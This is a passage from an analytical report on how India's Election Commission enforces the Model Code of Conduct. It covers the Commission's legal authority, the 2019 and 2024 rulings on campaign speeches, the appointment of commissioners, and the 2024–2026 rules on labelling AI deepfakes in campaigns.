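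The Commission has used paragraph 16A to enforce a filing deadline, but there is no known case of it suspending or withdrawing a party's recognition for breaching the Code itself. The difference between the two kinds of breach helps explain why. Nobody could dispute that the NPP had not filed its statement, and the party could end the suspension by filing it. A party can much more easily contest whether a chief minister's trip was official or whether a speech distorted a rival's record.

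The Commission has also refused to read paragraph 16A broadly. In November 2012 Subramanian Swamy, a politician opposed to Congress, asked it to derecognise that party over its use of funds. The Commission replied that the 1951 Act did not govern how parties spend their money and that any breach of tax law was outside its jurisdiction (Rediff, 2012). But the Commission can bring new conduct within the paragraph by issuing directions. According to the campaign group Common Cause, the Delhi High Court asked the Commission in July 2016, in a case the group had brought, to issue a direction under the paragraph's second limb to stop parties in power from promoting themselves with public money. The Commission then issued one. The AI-labelling instruction of October 2025 is also a direction, so a recognised party that persistently ignored it could in principle lose its symbol.

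### Where the Commission's authority comes from

Article 324 of the constitution gives the Commission control of elections but does not list its powers. The leading case arose in 1977, when the Commission cancelled the vote in a whole parliamentary constituency in Punjab after violence at the count, although the 1951 Act provided only for fresh polls at particular polling stations. A candidate, Mohinder Singh Gill, challenged the decision. The Supreme Court held that the Commission must follow an enacted law where one exists. Where the law is silent, it held, Article 324 is "a reservoir of power" for securing a free and fair election, but was not meant to create a "constitutional despot".

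In 1984 the court ruled that the Commission could not make law under the guise of directing an election. The Commission had used voting machines in part of a Kerala constituency although the law provided for ballot papers. The Commission's training slides cite this case in support of its powers, while A.G. Noorani, the lawyer who wrote the Frontline essay, cites it against them. Both readings have some support, because the judges let the Commission fill gaps with orders but not legislate. However, a standing rule that applies to every party at every election looks a lot like legislation.

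Noorani concluded that paragraph 16A was clearly void. He argued that Seshan had usurped parliament's power, put a rule about conduct into an order about symbols, and violated the freedom to form associations, since the 1951 Act lets the Commission register parties but not deregister them. The last point is the weakest, because a party that loses recognition remains registered and can still contest elections, though without its reserved symbol. The courts have been more favourable to the Commission on the wider question of its powers. The Supreme Court upheld the Symbols Order in 1985, before paragraph 16A existed. More recently, the Delhi High Court rejected a party's claim that only the central government could make such rules, as *Delhi HC Upholds Election Symbols Order, Rejects Party's Challenge* reported. That party's complaints concerned the criteria for recognition, so neither case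 settled whether paragraph 16A is valid. In its 2013 judgment on manifestos, four years after Noorani wrote, the Supreme Court also described Article 324 as the source of the Commission's power to issue orders under the Code.

Ordinary election law also supports the Code. The training slides match many of the Code's rules to offences, including canvassing within 100 metres of a polling station, and holding public meetings or serving liquor in the last 48 hours before the end of polling. If a candidate's agent hands out cash the night before a vote, for example, this breaks Part I of the Code, and the Commission can censure the party within days. The bribery is also an offence under section 170 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code since 2024, so the police can open a case and a court can convict the agent. It is also a "corrupt practice" under section 123 of the 1951 Act,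 so a court can void the candidate's election.

The criminal route requires much more evidence. According to TaxGuru, a legal information site, the Supreme Court has stressed that carrying cash during an election does not by itself prove an offence, and that officers who seize money must record what links it to the suspected bribery. A High Court had quashed the police complaint in that case because the complaint did not identify the intended recipients or how they would be bribed.

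The overlap also leaves out the rules that matter most for the Code's purpose. The slides list no offence corresponding to Part VII's limits on grants, foundation stones and official aircraft, or to the clause against distortion. The 1951 Act treats some knowingly false statements about a candidate's personal character as a corrupt practice, but much political distortion concerns a rival's policies or record. The Commission therefore has only its own sanctions against most misuse of office and most misleading campaigning.

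The third support is the parties' consent, which shows mainly in how they respond to accusations. In 2003 Congress disputed the facts and complained of unequal treatment, and in 2026 it complained about the short deadline and the Commission's silence on its rivals. It did not rest its case on denying the Commission's authority to enforce the Code in either year. This consent saves the Commission from having to defend its powers in court after every order. Noorani gave a less flattering explanation, that no party in a divided political system would risk questioning the Commission. Either way, the support depends on parties continuing to believe that the Commission treats them alike, and Congress's complaints suggest how it could weaken.

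### The argument over making the Code law

Enacting the Code is the obvious way to settle its uncertain legal force, and in 1990 India's government tried to enact parts of it. An all-party committee on electoral reform, chaired by the law minister, Dinesh Goswami, reported that May. According to Frontline, it rejected enacting the whole Code and chose only provisions that were "vital and important". Most came from Part VII, such as the bans on using official aircraft for campaigning and on announcing grants. The committee wanted to make these breaches offences rather than corrupt practices, because a corrupt practice could cost a candidate the seat for something a minister had done. Goswami introduced a bill in the upper house on 30 May 1990, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison, a fine or both. The government fell that November, and the bill never became law.

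The Commission had long asked for a law of this kind, but by the end of the decade it had changed its mind. In a paper on electoral reform, it explained that it had wanted statutory backing when the Code was dormant, but that experience since then had persuaded it otherwise. Its main argument was that courts would be too slow. A campaign lasted about 14 days, so a court could not be expected to rule on even a first-day breach before the campaign ended. Cases would pile up after the election, when offenders had already benefited, whereas an order from the Commission could take effect at once.

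Noorani called this "legal illiteracy and administrative nonsense". He wrote that nobody had proposed sending every breach to court, and that the Commission could react quickly by launching a prosecution. In his view, the Commission had acquired powers under Seshan that nobody had granted, had enjoyed them and did not want to give them up.

The Commission was right that courts can take a long time to reach a verdict, even when prosecution starts quickly. A minister who faces trial in two years may still think the announcement worth making. But this shows only that a law would not be enough by itself. Bribery is already both an offence and a breach of the Code, and the Commission can respond to it without waiting for a conviction. The Commission can be slow too, and in 2003 it took 36 days to issue a final order after its notice to Congress.

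The Commission has a better reason to dislike a statute than any it gave. Its powers under Article 324 are strongest where parliament has not legislated. If parliament enacted Part VII, the Commission would have to follow parliament's definitions, exceptions and procedures, and ministers could use them as a defence. A government could also amend the law to suit itself. This gives some support to Noorani's suspicion about the Commission's motives, but it is also a respectable argument for leaving the rules with a body that the party in power does not run.

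The proposal came up again in 2013, when a parliamentary committee on law and justice recommended making the Code part of the 1951 Act. In 2015 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, suggested a narrower change: restricting government advertising in the six months before a legislature's term ends. This would have covered campaigns like "India Shining" that run before the Code takes effect. Neither proposal has become law.

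### Rules by letter

The Code has no statute behind it, and the Commission expands it by issuing letters. The Election Commission of India's 2024 compendium devotes about six pages to the Code itself and nearly 200 to instructions issued under it. It indexes 66 dated letters, the earliest from 1984. One from 1998 restricts official tours and leave for officers whose spouses are active in politics. Another, from 2019, concerns photographs of Modi and Delhi's chief minister on display boards in the Delhi metro. The Commission can also loosen rules this way. Part VII forbids ministers to combine official visits with campaigning, but a standing instruction has exempted the prime minister since October 2014. A deputy election commissioner confirmed the exemption to reporters in 2019, according to Scroll.in.

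The latest extension of the code concerns retired officials. On 9 November 2026 the Commission wrote to the governments of Goa, Manipur, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand, which are due to vote early in 2027. The Hitavada's *MCC rules now applicable to retd Govt officials engaged by States* (2026) reported that the restrictions on serving government employees would now cover retired officials and others whom states employ or engage. They may not campaign, use their positions to favour a party, or call officers who are running the election to official discussions, whether in person or by video. A senior official told reporters that the Commission had received complaints about retired employees holding such meetings.

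A state government could not easily have a serving official pressure election staff, but it could rehire a retired one to do it. The Commission closed this loophole by analogy with its rules for serving officials. Prokerala's *ECI tightens political neutrality rules for retired officials* (2026) quoted the Commission's reminder that it had already told government employees to take "scrupulous care" not to lend their authority to any party. The compendium lists guidelines on government servants' conduct from 1984 and 1991, so the principle is old, though its application to retired officials is new.

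The retired officials never agreed to the Code, and neither they nor the parties had to agree to the extension. The Commission warned that it would view breaches seriously but specified no penalty, and it told the states to ensure compliance. Retired officials have no party symbol to lose and may have no career left to protect, so much of the enforcement will fall to the governments that hired them. Some of those governments may want such meetings to take place.

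## Where the Code failed in the 2019 and 2024 general elections

The Commission takes little risk when it transfers a district official or censures a state minister. The 2019 and 2024 general elections tested whether it would act as readily against the leaders of the largest parties. India voted in seven phases both times, from 11 April to 19 May in 2019 and from 19 April to 1 June in 2024, so a speech might reach some people on the eve of their vote and others weeks before it. Cameras had recorded the speeches, and nobody seriously disputed what was said. The AI-made clips that also circulated in 2024 played no part in the complaints against the leaders. The Commission only had to decide whether the words broke the Code, and to do so in time to affect the voting.

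### The bans of April 2019

On 7 April 2019 Mayawati, the leader of the Bahujan Samaj Party, called on Muslims at a rally in Deoband, Uttar Pradesh, to vote as a bloc against the BJP. Yogi Adityanath, the state's BJP chief minister, responded on 9 April by comparing the election to a battle between Muslim and Hindu gods and saying that Hindus had "no option" but to support his party, The Express Tribune reported. Both speeches look like clear breaches of the Code's ban on communal appeals. The Commission gave Mayawati until 12 April to explain. She missed the deadline, and three days later the Commission had still not acted.

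On 15 April 2019 the Supreme Court heard a petition about politicians who used religion and caste to seek votes. According to The Leaflet's *After saying they were "toothless", EC bars Mayawati and Yogi Adityanath* (2019), the judges asked whether the Commission knew what powers it had. Its representative answered that it was "toothless" and could not bar anyone from contesting. Business Standard reported that the bench, led by Chief Justice Ranjan Gogoi, threatened to call in the chief election commissioner within half an hour. Within an hour of the hearing, the Commission used Article 324 to bar Adityanath from campaigning for 72 hours and Mayawati for 48.

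The Commission banned two more politicians from campaigning the same day. It banned Azam Khan, a Samajwadi Party candidate, for 72 hours for an indecent remark he had made the day before about his BJP opponent, Jaya Prada. It banned Maneka Gandhi, a BJP minister in the national government, for 48 hours for suggesting to Muslim voters that she would be slow to help them if they did not vote for her. On 16 April the Supreme Court said that the Commission had "woken up" and refused to hear Mayawati's challenge to her ban, according to Firstpost's *Supreme Court refuses to hear Mayawati's plea against campaign ban* (2019).

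"Toothless" was partly accurate, since the Commission cannot disqualify a candidate over a speech. But the court gave it no new power that day. The Commission could have used Article 324 as soon as Mayawati spoke, but did so only after the judges had embarrassed it. By then Deoband had already voted on 11 April, as had Meerut, where Adityanath made his remarks.

### Six clearances and a dissent

The complaints against Narendra Modi, the prime minister, and Amit Shah, then president of the BJP, took longer. Congress objected to how their speeches used religion and the armed forces. At Wardha on 1 April, Modi attacked Rahul Gandhi for standing in Wayanad, a constituency in Kerala, and at Nanded on 6 April he reportedly described Wayanad as a place where the country's majority is in the minority. The Commission had advised parties to keep the armed forces out of their campaigns. In February,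 Indian aircraft had struck Balakot in Pakistan after militants killed 40 paramilitary police at Pulwama. At Latur on 9 April, Modi asked first-time voters to dedicate their votes to the men who carried out the strike.

On 29 April Sushmita Dev, a Congress member of parliament, asked the Supreme Court to make the Commission decide the complaints. Her petition also accused Modi of holding a rally in Gujarat after voting there on 23 April, Scroll.in reported. The Commission cleared the Wardha speech on 30 April and the Latur speech on 1 May, according to LatestLY (2019). On 2 May Congress's lawyer told the court that the Commission had decided only two of eleven complaints, and the judges gave it until 6 May to decide the rest, according to Bar and Bench. The Commission cleared a third speech on 2 May, two more on 3 May and a sixth on 4 May.

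The Commission published little reasoning for its decisions. The Quint's *EC Clears Modi’s Varanasi, Nanded Speeches; 5 Clean Chits Till Now* quotes the Nanded ruling, in which the Commission said it had obtained a report from the state's chief electoral officer, examined the matter in detail and found no violation. The Commission did not explain there why a remark about the majority being in the minority was not an appeal to communal feeling.

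The Hindu's *EC’s clean chit to PM came amid dissent* (2019) reported that Ashok Lavasa, one of the three commissioners, had dissented on four of Modi's speeches and one of Shah's, and that the other two had outvoted him. ThePrint's *Left ‘irrelevant, meaningless’, dissenting EC Ashok Lavasa boycotts poll panel meets* (2019) counted three of Modi's and one of Shah's. On Latur, it reported that the majority held that Modi had not directly asked for votes for his own party, while Lavasa thought he had plainly invoked the armed forces in a campaign, which the Commission's guidelines forbade. Lavasa's reading seems better, because a prime minister who asks for votes in honour of an air strike his government ordered is in effect asking for votes for his party, even if he doesn't name it.

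The law governing the Commission prefers unanimity but lets a majority decide, so the outcomes were valid. Lavasa objected to the Commission keeping his view off the record. On 16 May he wrote to Sunil Arora, the chief election commissioner, that it seemed "futile" to take part in Code cases until the Commission recorded minority decisions. According to NDTV, he had stopped attending those meetings after 4 May, and from then on the Commission sent out notices but decided no more complaints under the Code. Voting ended on 19 May.

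Arora replied that commissioners need not be "clones of each other", but that past disagreements had mostly stayed inside the Commission or surfaced later in retired members' books. He also argued that decisions on Code complaints are not quasi-judicial (similar to court rulings), so they need not record a dissent. Firstpost defended this as the Commission's established convention. In *Differences between Election Commissioners* (2019), Vinod Rai, formerly India's chief government auditor, wrote that the differences were no cause for disquiet, but he called for more transparency.

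On 21 May, two days after the last vote, Arora and the third commissioner, Sushil Chandra, overruled Lavasa again. The Commission would note all three members' views in its internal proceedings but leave them out of its orders, ThePrint reported. Vihar Durve, an activist, then requested the dissent notes under India's Right to Information Act. The Commission refused, citing an exemption for information that could endanger someone's life or physical safety, and an information commissioner let the refusal stand. The Commission's reasoning is hard to follow, because publication would presumably have exposed Lavasa the most, and he wanted his views on record.

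### Letters to party presidents in 2024

On 21 April 2024, at Banswara in Rajasthan, Modi told a rally that Congress would collect people's wealth and give it to infiltrators and to those who have more children. Listeners widely took him to mean Muslims. The next day a Commission spokesperson declined to comment. The BJP also made complaints, including one that Rahul Gandhi had made false allegations about Modi at Kottayam in Kerala on 18 April.

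On 25 April the Commission sent near-identical letters to the BJP president, J.P. Nadda, and the Congress president, Mallikarjun Kharge. According to The Pioneer, this was the first time the Commission had formally taken up a Code complaint against Modi. Yet the letter to Nadda did not name Modi. It attached complaints from Congress and two Communist parties and asked for a reply by 29 April.

The Election Commission of India presented this as a deliberate change. It said in a press note that it had previously sent notices to individual leaders, but that its advisory of 1 March had opened a "new course" by addressing party presidents and other senior office-holders. This approach has some justification, because a party chooses its own star campaigners, the leaders whose travel does not count towards a candidate's spending limit, and its president can instruct all of them at once. But the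 Commission did not apply it consistently. During the same campaign, it had served notices directly on Dilip Ghosh of the BJP, Randeep Surjewala and Supriya Shrinate of Congress, and Atishi of the Aam Aadmi Party (Maktoob Media, 2024).

Nadda and Kharge each defended their party's speakers and asked for action against the other side, according to The Week (2024). The Commission ruled on 22 May, 27 days after its notices. It told Nadda that his defence was "not tenable", that he had not explicitly denied the speeches, and that the BJP's star campaigners should stop campaigning on religious or communal lines. The Wire noted that the Commission again avoided naming Modi. Deccan Herald reported that the Commission also said Congress's campaigners were not to give a "false impression" that the Constitution would be abolished or sold, or to make potentially divisive remarks about the social make-up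 of the armed forces. Neither party nor any speaker received a penalty.

### What the record establishes

Delay is the best-documented failure, because it can be shown without interpreting the speeches. The table compares the date of each decision with polling day in the place where the leader spoke. The 2019 polling days come from the Election Commission of India's *Announcement of Schedule for General Elections to Lok Sabha* (2019).

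| Speaker and place | Speech | Local polling | Decision | Days taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayawati, Deoband | 7 April 2019 | 11 April | 15 April | 8 | 48-hour ban |
| Adityanath, Meerut | 9 April 2019 | 11 April | 15 April | 6 | 72-hour ban |
| Khan, Rampur | 14 April 2019 | 23 April | 15 April | 1 | 72-hour ban |
| Modi, Wardha | 1 April 2019 | 11 April | 30 April | 29 | Cleared |
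| Modi, Nanded | 6 April 2019 | 18 April | 3 May | 27 | Cleared |
| Modi, Latur | 9 April 2019 | 18 April | 1 May | 22 | Cleared |
| Modi, Barmer | 21 April 2019 | 29 April | 2 May | 11 | Cleared |
| Modi, Patan | 21 April 2019 | 23 April | 4 May | 13 | Cleared |
| Modi, Varanasi | 25 April 2019 | 19 May | 3 May | 8 | Cleared |
| Gandhi, Kottayam | 18 April 2024 | 26 April | 22 May | 34 | Direction to party |
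| Modi, Banswara | 21 April 2024 | 26 April | 22 May | 31 | Direction to party |

In nine of the eleven cases, the local audience had voted before the Commission decided. Some delay is reasonable, since the Commission has to obtain a transcript and hear the accused, and its clearances mention reports from state officials. But in April 2019 it acted within an hour of being rebuked in court, and it began ruling on Modi's speeches the day after Dev went to court. This timing suggests that the Commission was not delaying its decisions to gather evidence.

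It is nearly as clear that the penalties were weak. Mayawati lost two days of a campaign that had more than a month left, and television had already carried her offending words well beyond the rally. Khan received a second ban, of 48 hours, about two weeks after his first. *New Lows in the Indian General Election Campaign* (2019), a brief from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, calls the Commission's record on inflammatory speeches "poor" despite the short bans. Nobody can show how candidates would have spoken without the bans, and Adityanath may have cared a lot about losing three days. The 2024 directions are harder to defend as a deterrent, because the Commission rejected the BJP's excuse but imposed no penalty.

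The most contested charge against the Commission is that it treated the parties unequally, but it has a real defence. Two of the four politicians it barred on 15 April 2019 belonged to the ruling party, and one of them, Adityanath, shared the longest ban. On 24 April it censured Gulab Chand Kataria, a BJP leader in Rajasthan, although Lavasa reportedly wanted a police case and a 72-hour ban. In 2024 it counted about 425 major complaints, 170 from Congress, 95 from the BJP and 160 from others, and said it had acted on or disposed of 400.

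Those figures show that the Commission was busy, and probably fair in most routine matters. They are weaker evidence about bias than they seem, because "disposed of" includes complaints that the Commission dismissed. The Commission acknowledged in the same press note that complaints about divisive statements by top star campaigners were still pending. It had cleared about 94 per cent of its caseload but left some of the most important cases until last.

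The Commission treated politicians unequally by rank. In 2024 less senior politicians received notices in their own names, while Modi and Gandhi did not, which favoured the leaders of both large parties. It is reasonable to suspect that the Commission favoured the BJP in particular, since it cleared the prime minister six times, at least three of them over Lavasa's objections, but this is not proven. The Commission made the suspicion harder to disprove by withholding Lavasa's reasons. S.Y. Quraishi, a former chief election commissioner, argued in ThePrint's interview *Why SC judgement on CEC won't let him become caged parrot* that the affair had significantly damaged the Commission's reputation.

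Critics in 2024 objected to the similar treatment of the two parties, and The Wire doubted that sending them similar letters would ease worries about leniency towards the government. The complaints against the parties differed in kind. Telling voters that a rival will give their property to a religious minority stirs up one community against another, whereas warning that a rival will scrap the Constitution is closer to the exaggeration that Part I's distortion clause covers. Even if both were breaches, it seems odd that they drew nearly the same response on the same day.

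The evidence from these two elections is weakest for breaches outside the Code's period, because every speech in the table fell within it. In March 2019 Ahmed Patel, a senior Congress politician, asked publicly whether the Commission was holding back the schedule until Modi finished his official engagements. The dates give that suggestion little support. The Commission announced the election on 10 March, 85 days before the lower house's term was to expire, compared with 87 days in 2014 under a Congress-led government. Still, the Code does not apply before the announcement. Timing also matters at the end of the period, since the directions of 22 May 2024 came ten days before the last vote and the Code lapsed in early June.

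### Who chooses the commissioners

Much depends on the judgement of the three election commissioners, so how they are appointed matters. Article 324 leaves appointments to the president, subject to any law that parliament makes. For more than seven decades parliament passed no such law, and presidents appointed whomever the prime minister recommended. In March 2023, in *Anoop Baranwal v Union of India*, five Supreme Court judges ordered that a committee of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should advise the president until parliament legislated.

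Parliament passed a new Act that December, replacing the chief justice on the selection committee with a cabinet minister whom the prime minister nominates. Datta's (2026) opinion in *Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India* reproduces the Act's main sections. A search committee headed by the law minister draws up a list of five names, but the selection committee may also consider people who are not on the list. A vacancy on the selection committee does not invalidate its choices.

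Critics object that the government always has two of the three votes on the committee that selects election commissioners, as it did when the Act was first used in early 2024. One commissioner had retired and another, Arun Goel, had unexpectedly resigned, which left only the chief. The Supreme Court agreed to hear an urgent request on 15 March to halt new appointments, but according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenges to the Appointment of Election Commissioners Act, 2023*, the president appointed two commissioners on 14 March. The committee consisted of Modi, Shah and Adhir Ranjan Chowdhury, who led Congress in the lower house. Chowdhury dissented because he had seen the shortlist only ten minutes before the meeting. When Modi spoke at Banswara five weeks later, two of the three commissioners responsible for judging the speech had been selected by a committee he chaired.

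That does not show that either of them favoured him. The failures of 2019 also predate the Act, and all the commissioners of that year, including Lavasa, were appointed under the older system, in which the government chose alone. The Act gives the opposition a seat on the selection committee and a chance to object. It is still a retreat from the 2023 ruling, though the interim committee never chose anyone because no post on the Commission fell vacant before parliament acted. The stronger complaint is that an opposition party has less reason to trust the Commission to treat all parties alike when it knows the government can always outvote it on appointments.

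The Act's defenders say that the court's committee was a stopgap. In May 2026 the judges hearing the challenge themselves observed that the 2023 ruling filled a vacuum and did not require parliament to adopt any particular structure, according to Lokmat Times' *SC verdict on appointment of Election Commissioners was to fill vaccum* (2026). The challengers answer, in Supreme Court Observer's *ECI Appointments Act, 2023*, that parliament may design the procedure as it likes, but that Article 324 itself bars the government from dominating it. The dispute is therefore over whether the 2023 ruling laid down a principle or only provided a temporary fix.

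The government's lawyers also argued that such a question needed at least five judges, and on 23 September 2026 the two-judge bench split on that point. Justice Satish Chandra Sharma favoured sending the case to a larger bench, but Justice Dipankar Datta refused and used his opinion to question the Act. He said a minister picked by the prime minister could not be expected to oppose him. He accepted that leaving out the chief justice might survive a direct challenge, but said the Act also had to pass a "perception test", according to The New Indian Express' *PM-picked minister can't defy him* (2026).

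The case went to five judges anyway because of the split. On 8 December 2026 they set the hearing for 19 January 2027 and asked for written submissions within two weeks, according to The New Indian Express' *Five-judge SC bench to hear challenge to 2023 law* (2026). The Act remains in force because the court refused to suspend it in January 2024. The last commissioner appointed under the older system retired in February 2025, and every member of the Commission since then has been appointed under the new procedure. The current members are due to run five state elections early in 2027, possibly before the judges rule.

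## India's AI labelling rules and how parties followed them, 2024 to 2026

The Commission sent parties its first instructions on deepfakes on 6 May 2024, 17 days after voting began in the general election and while it was still considering the complaints about Modi's Banswara speech. Labelling rules followed in January and October 2025. The Commission's requirements became more specific with each document, but it never stated the consequences of ignoring them.

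### From removal to labels

A court case helped prompt the letter of May 2024, in which the Commission cites directions from the Delhi High Court in a public-interest petition. TaxGuru's *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024) reproduces the full text. In the letter, the Commission told parties to keep deepfakes that break existing rules off their accounts. If one appeared, the party had to remove it within three hours of noticing it, and identify and warn the person responsible. Parties also had to report fake accounts using their names to the platform and, if the accounts stayed up, to the Grievance Appellate Committee, a government body that hears appeals against platforms' decisions.

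Much of the letter lists laws that already applied. Fraudulently using another person's digital identity, for example, can bring three years in prison, and forgery can bring two. These penalties fall on individuals, after a trial. The Commission also cited the Code's clause against distortion and noted that it had extended the Code to parties' online posts in October 2013. The letter added no penalty for a party, since the warning it required was one the party would give its own staff. The deadline was also lenient, because the three hours began only when the party noticed the post.

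The second instruction, on 16 January 2025, was softer in tone but covered more material. The Commission "advises" parties to label AI content prominently, as quoted by Scroll.in. According to *Use AI transparently* (Joy, 2025), the advice also covered leaders, candidates and star campaigners, and applied to anything that AI had generated or "significantly altered". The Commission suggested notices such as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" and "Synthetic Content". Even obvious spoofs now needed a label. But the Commission set no size or position for the label, so a party could comply with small, faint text.

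The third instruction, on 24 October 2025, closed that gap by requiring a label to fill a tenth of the display or run for the first tenth of an audio clip. *Contaminating level-playing field* (Joy, 2025) lists further duties. Labels on videos must appear at the top of the screen. The party must name whoever made the material in a caption or in the file's metadata. It must also keep internal records of all its AI campaign material, with the creators' details and timestamps, and show them to the Commission on request. The three-hour deadline for removing misleading content from official accounts now starts when the party notices the post or when anyone, including a rival, reports it. Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) adds that the instruction covers all general elections and by-elections until further orders.

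Some of these terms are weaker than they look. Messaging apps often strip metadata, so if a party names the maker only there, few people who receive the clip as a forward can see the name. The October text also dropped the word "significantly" and covers any "AI-altered" image. Read literally, it requires a label over a tenth of a rally photograph if someone used AI to brighten the sky. Parties are unlikely to label such minor edits, and widespread small breaches make the rule harder to enforce against serious ones.

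None of the three instructions names a penalty for a party. LatestLY (2025) reported that the October advisory holds parties, candidates and campaign teams accountable for compliance, without saying how. The firmest language came between the second and third instructions, shortly before Bihar voted, when the Election Commission of India promised in its 9 October press note, *ECI directs political parties to adhere to MCC and relevant guidelines* (2025), to deal "strictly" with violations. Patna Press reported that officers in all 243 constituencies would monitor posts, and that the Commission would treat unlabelled posts as breaches of the Code. That would expose a party to any of the Commission's usual sanctions.

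There is also no sign that the Commission consulted the parties. In May 2024 it relied on its constitutional duty to run fair elections and on the High Court. Its October 2025 rules took effect at once, two days after the information technology ministry published similar draft rules for platforms for public comment. By contrast, before the Commission wrote its manifesto guidelines in 2014, it had at least heard the views of 30 parties at a meeting. A similar meeting on AI might have produced a workable distinction between retouching a photograph and faking one.

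### Delhi, January 2025

The Commission's second instruction followed a dispute over videos posted by the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), which then governed Delhi and was defending it against the BJP. The Code had been in force since the Commission announced the Delhi election on 7 January. On 10 and 13 January, AAP's official X account posted AI-made videos of Modi and Shah. One put BJP leaders' faces on the villains of a 1990s Hindi film and rewrote the dialogue to be about the election.

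Delhi police opened cases on 14 January, one day after the later post. Outlook Business' *EC Calls for 'Responsible Use of AI' in Delhi Election Campaigns* reports four, including one over an altered picture of Modi wearing a luxury watch. The Free Press Journal (2025) reports five, only four of which concerned AI. The police alleged that the material was defamatory and misleading. They could not have cited a missing label, because the Commission did not ask for labels until 16 January. AAP replied that false cases were the BJP's usual practice before elections.

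That reply was self-serving, but AAP had some reason to distrust the police. Delhi's police answer to the national home ministry, which Shah headed, so they were investigating a party for mocking their own minister. The problem extends beyond the BJP. Tech Policy Press reports that Kolkata's police, who answered to Mamata Banerjee's government in West Bengal, threatened people who had shared a synthetic video of her. The police can act faster than a court, but they cannot be relied on to be neutral when a complaint concerns the politicians they work for.

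Both parties kept making such videos after the January advisory. BOOM (2025), an Indian fact-checking site, described AAP clips that cast BJP leaders as Harry Potter villains and BJP clips that put Arvind Kejriwal, AAP's leader, into a famous scene from the film *Deewar*. Both parties had also reworked scenes from the web series *Panchayat* and marked the results as spoofs. Labels are least necessary on jokes like these, because viewers are unlikely to mistake them for news footage.

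AAP was less candid about a video of a palace-like building that it presented as Modi's planned new residence. In *AAP Shares AI-Generated Video As Real Visuals Of PM Modi's New Residence*, Chowdhury (2025) reported on 28 January that the footage was entirely AI-generated. It had incorrect reflections and unnatural water flow, and BOOM traced it to tools such as OpenAI's Sora. AAP also shared a public-service advertisement in which the actor Pankaj Tripathi warns about financial fraud, altered with AI audio so that he appeared to attack the BJP. BOOM reported no action by the Commission over either clip. Business Standard's *AAP files complaint against BJP for spreading fake video on Delhi roads* reports that AAP itself complained to the Commission that the BJP was in "blatant violation" of the Code.

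The Delhi campaign suggests that parties will label AI content voluntarily when the label doesn't weaken it. A party loses nothing by labelling a parody, but a label on the residence video would have defeated the video's purpose. The advice was therefore probably least effective for the material that misled people most.

### Bihar and Assam, before the Code applied

The best-known AI video of the Bihar election appeared on 10 September 2025, 26 days before the Code took effect, when Congress's Bihar branch posted a 36-second clip on X that showed Modi with his late mother. BOOM's *FIR Filed Against Congress for AI Clip on PM Modi, Late Mother* reported that Delhi's police opened a case three days later, after a complaint from an official of the BJP's Delhi branch. The case named no suspects, and its charges included forgery, defamation and criminal conspiracy. The complainant objected that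 the clip maligned Modi and offended women's dignity, and an AI notice on the clip would not have removed either objection.

The Commission announced the Bihar polls on 6 October and issued its press note on AI videos three days later. By 24 October it had learned of synthetic videos that showed political leaders delivering "electorally sensitive messages". It did not name the leaders or their parties, so outsiders cannot tell whether its monitoring in Bihar caught an official account or only anonymous ones. In November, according to The Quint, Modi warned the BJP's women organisers in Bihar to watch for AI use by opponents.

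In September 2025 the BJP's Assam branch posted AI videos that depicted Muslims as illegal immigrants and attacked Congress leaders. Congress complained to the police. The OECD's *AI-Generated Video by Assam BJP Sparks Communal Tensions and Legal Action* records this episode in a software-written summary, so its details deserve some caution. In February 2026 the same branch shared a video of the state's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, shooting at framed photographs of men in skullcaps. Congress again complained to the police, and opponents of such content filed petitions in court. Hazarika's *ECI warns against AI in poll campaign* reports that the BJP deleted the video and removed a member of its social media team.

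Deleting a post and disciplining whoever made it is roughly what the Commission had asked of parties in May 2024. But the Commission did not announce the Assam election until 15 March 2026, so the Code did not apply to either set of videos. The October 2025 instruction covers elections, and it probably did not bind a party weeks before one had been called. The BJP seems to have acted because of the outcry. Governing parties have used the days before an announcement to campaign outside the Code since at least "India Shining" in 2004, and AI has made it cheap for any party to do the same.

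A label would have done little good in Assam because viewers already knew that Sarma had never fired at those photographs. Critics were objecting to communal hatred, since an official party account had endorsed the idea. The Code's ban on appeals to communal feeling would have fitted the video better than any rule about AI if it had appeared five weeks later.

### West Bengal, with the Code in force

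When Gyanesh Kumar, the chief election commissioner, announced the five elections of 2026, he said that officers in every state would watch for deepfakes and either have them taken down or ask the police to open a case. Two clips from West Bengal soon showed how hard this is.

In the last weeks of the campaign, a video appeared to show Humayun Kabir, a former minister in Banerjee's party who had allied himself with a Muslim party, discussing a 10-billion-rupee deal in which the BJP would pay him to split the Muslim vote. Sarkar and Mittal, in *Electoral Integrity in the Age of Deepfakes*, wrote that later scrutiny suggested someone had altered portions with AI, while other parts of the footage appeared authentic. They trace its spread through WhatsApp, Facebook and X but do not name the person who first posted it or the people who examined it. Since it circulated as a secret recording, whoever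 altered it had good reason not to label it. They describe no official action against the clip, and the scrutiny came after it had spread.

The second clip surfaced hours before the second phase of polling and purported to show the state's education minister, Bratya Basu, accepting bribes. BJP leaders shared it on X. Even perfect compliance with a three-hour removal rule would have left Basu little time to answer. If the clip was genuine, removing it would have hidden evidence of corruption from people about to vote. A simpler rule in election law prohibits displaying election matter in a polling area in the 48 hours before voting ends, and in April 2026 the Commission reminded social media platforms to observe it. That rule applies whether or not a video is real, though it does little about private messages.

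The BJP won 208 of West Bengal's 294 seats. Sarkar and Mittal attribute the result mainly to long-standing discontent with Banerjee's government over corruption, jobs and women's safety, and call synthetic media an "accelerant". The size of the victory supports their main explanation well. They do not measure synthetic media's effect, which would be hard to do.

### What 19 videos and 11,000 posts can tell us

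The Quint's fact-checking team searched by keyword for election-related AI videos and found 19 that neither the people who posted them nor the platforms had labelled. The videos circulated between January and April 2026 in Assam, West Bengal, Kerala and Tamil Nadu.

The team sorted them into attacks on opponents, propaganda, advertisements for manifestos and welfare schemes, and miscellaneous memes. Some put invented scenes in plausible settings. When the Commission actually deployed extra security forces in West Bengal, a manipulated clip showed Banerjee telling an official that the situation was getting out of hand. Others were absurd, such as one showing Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin competing in Kerala's election.

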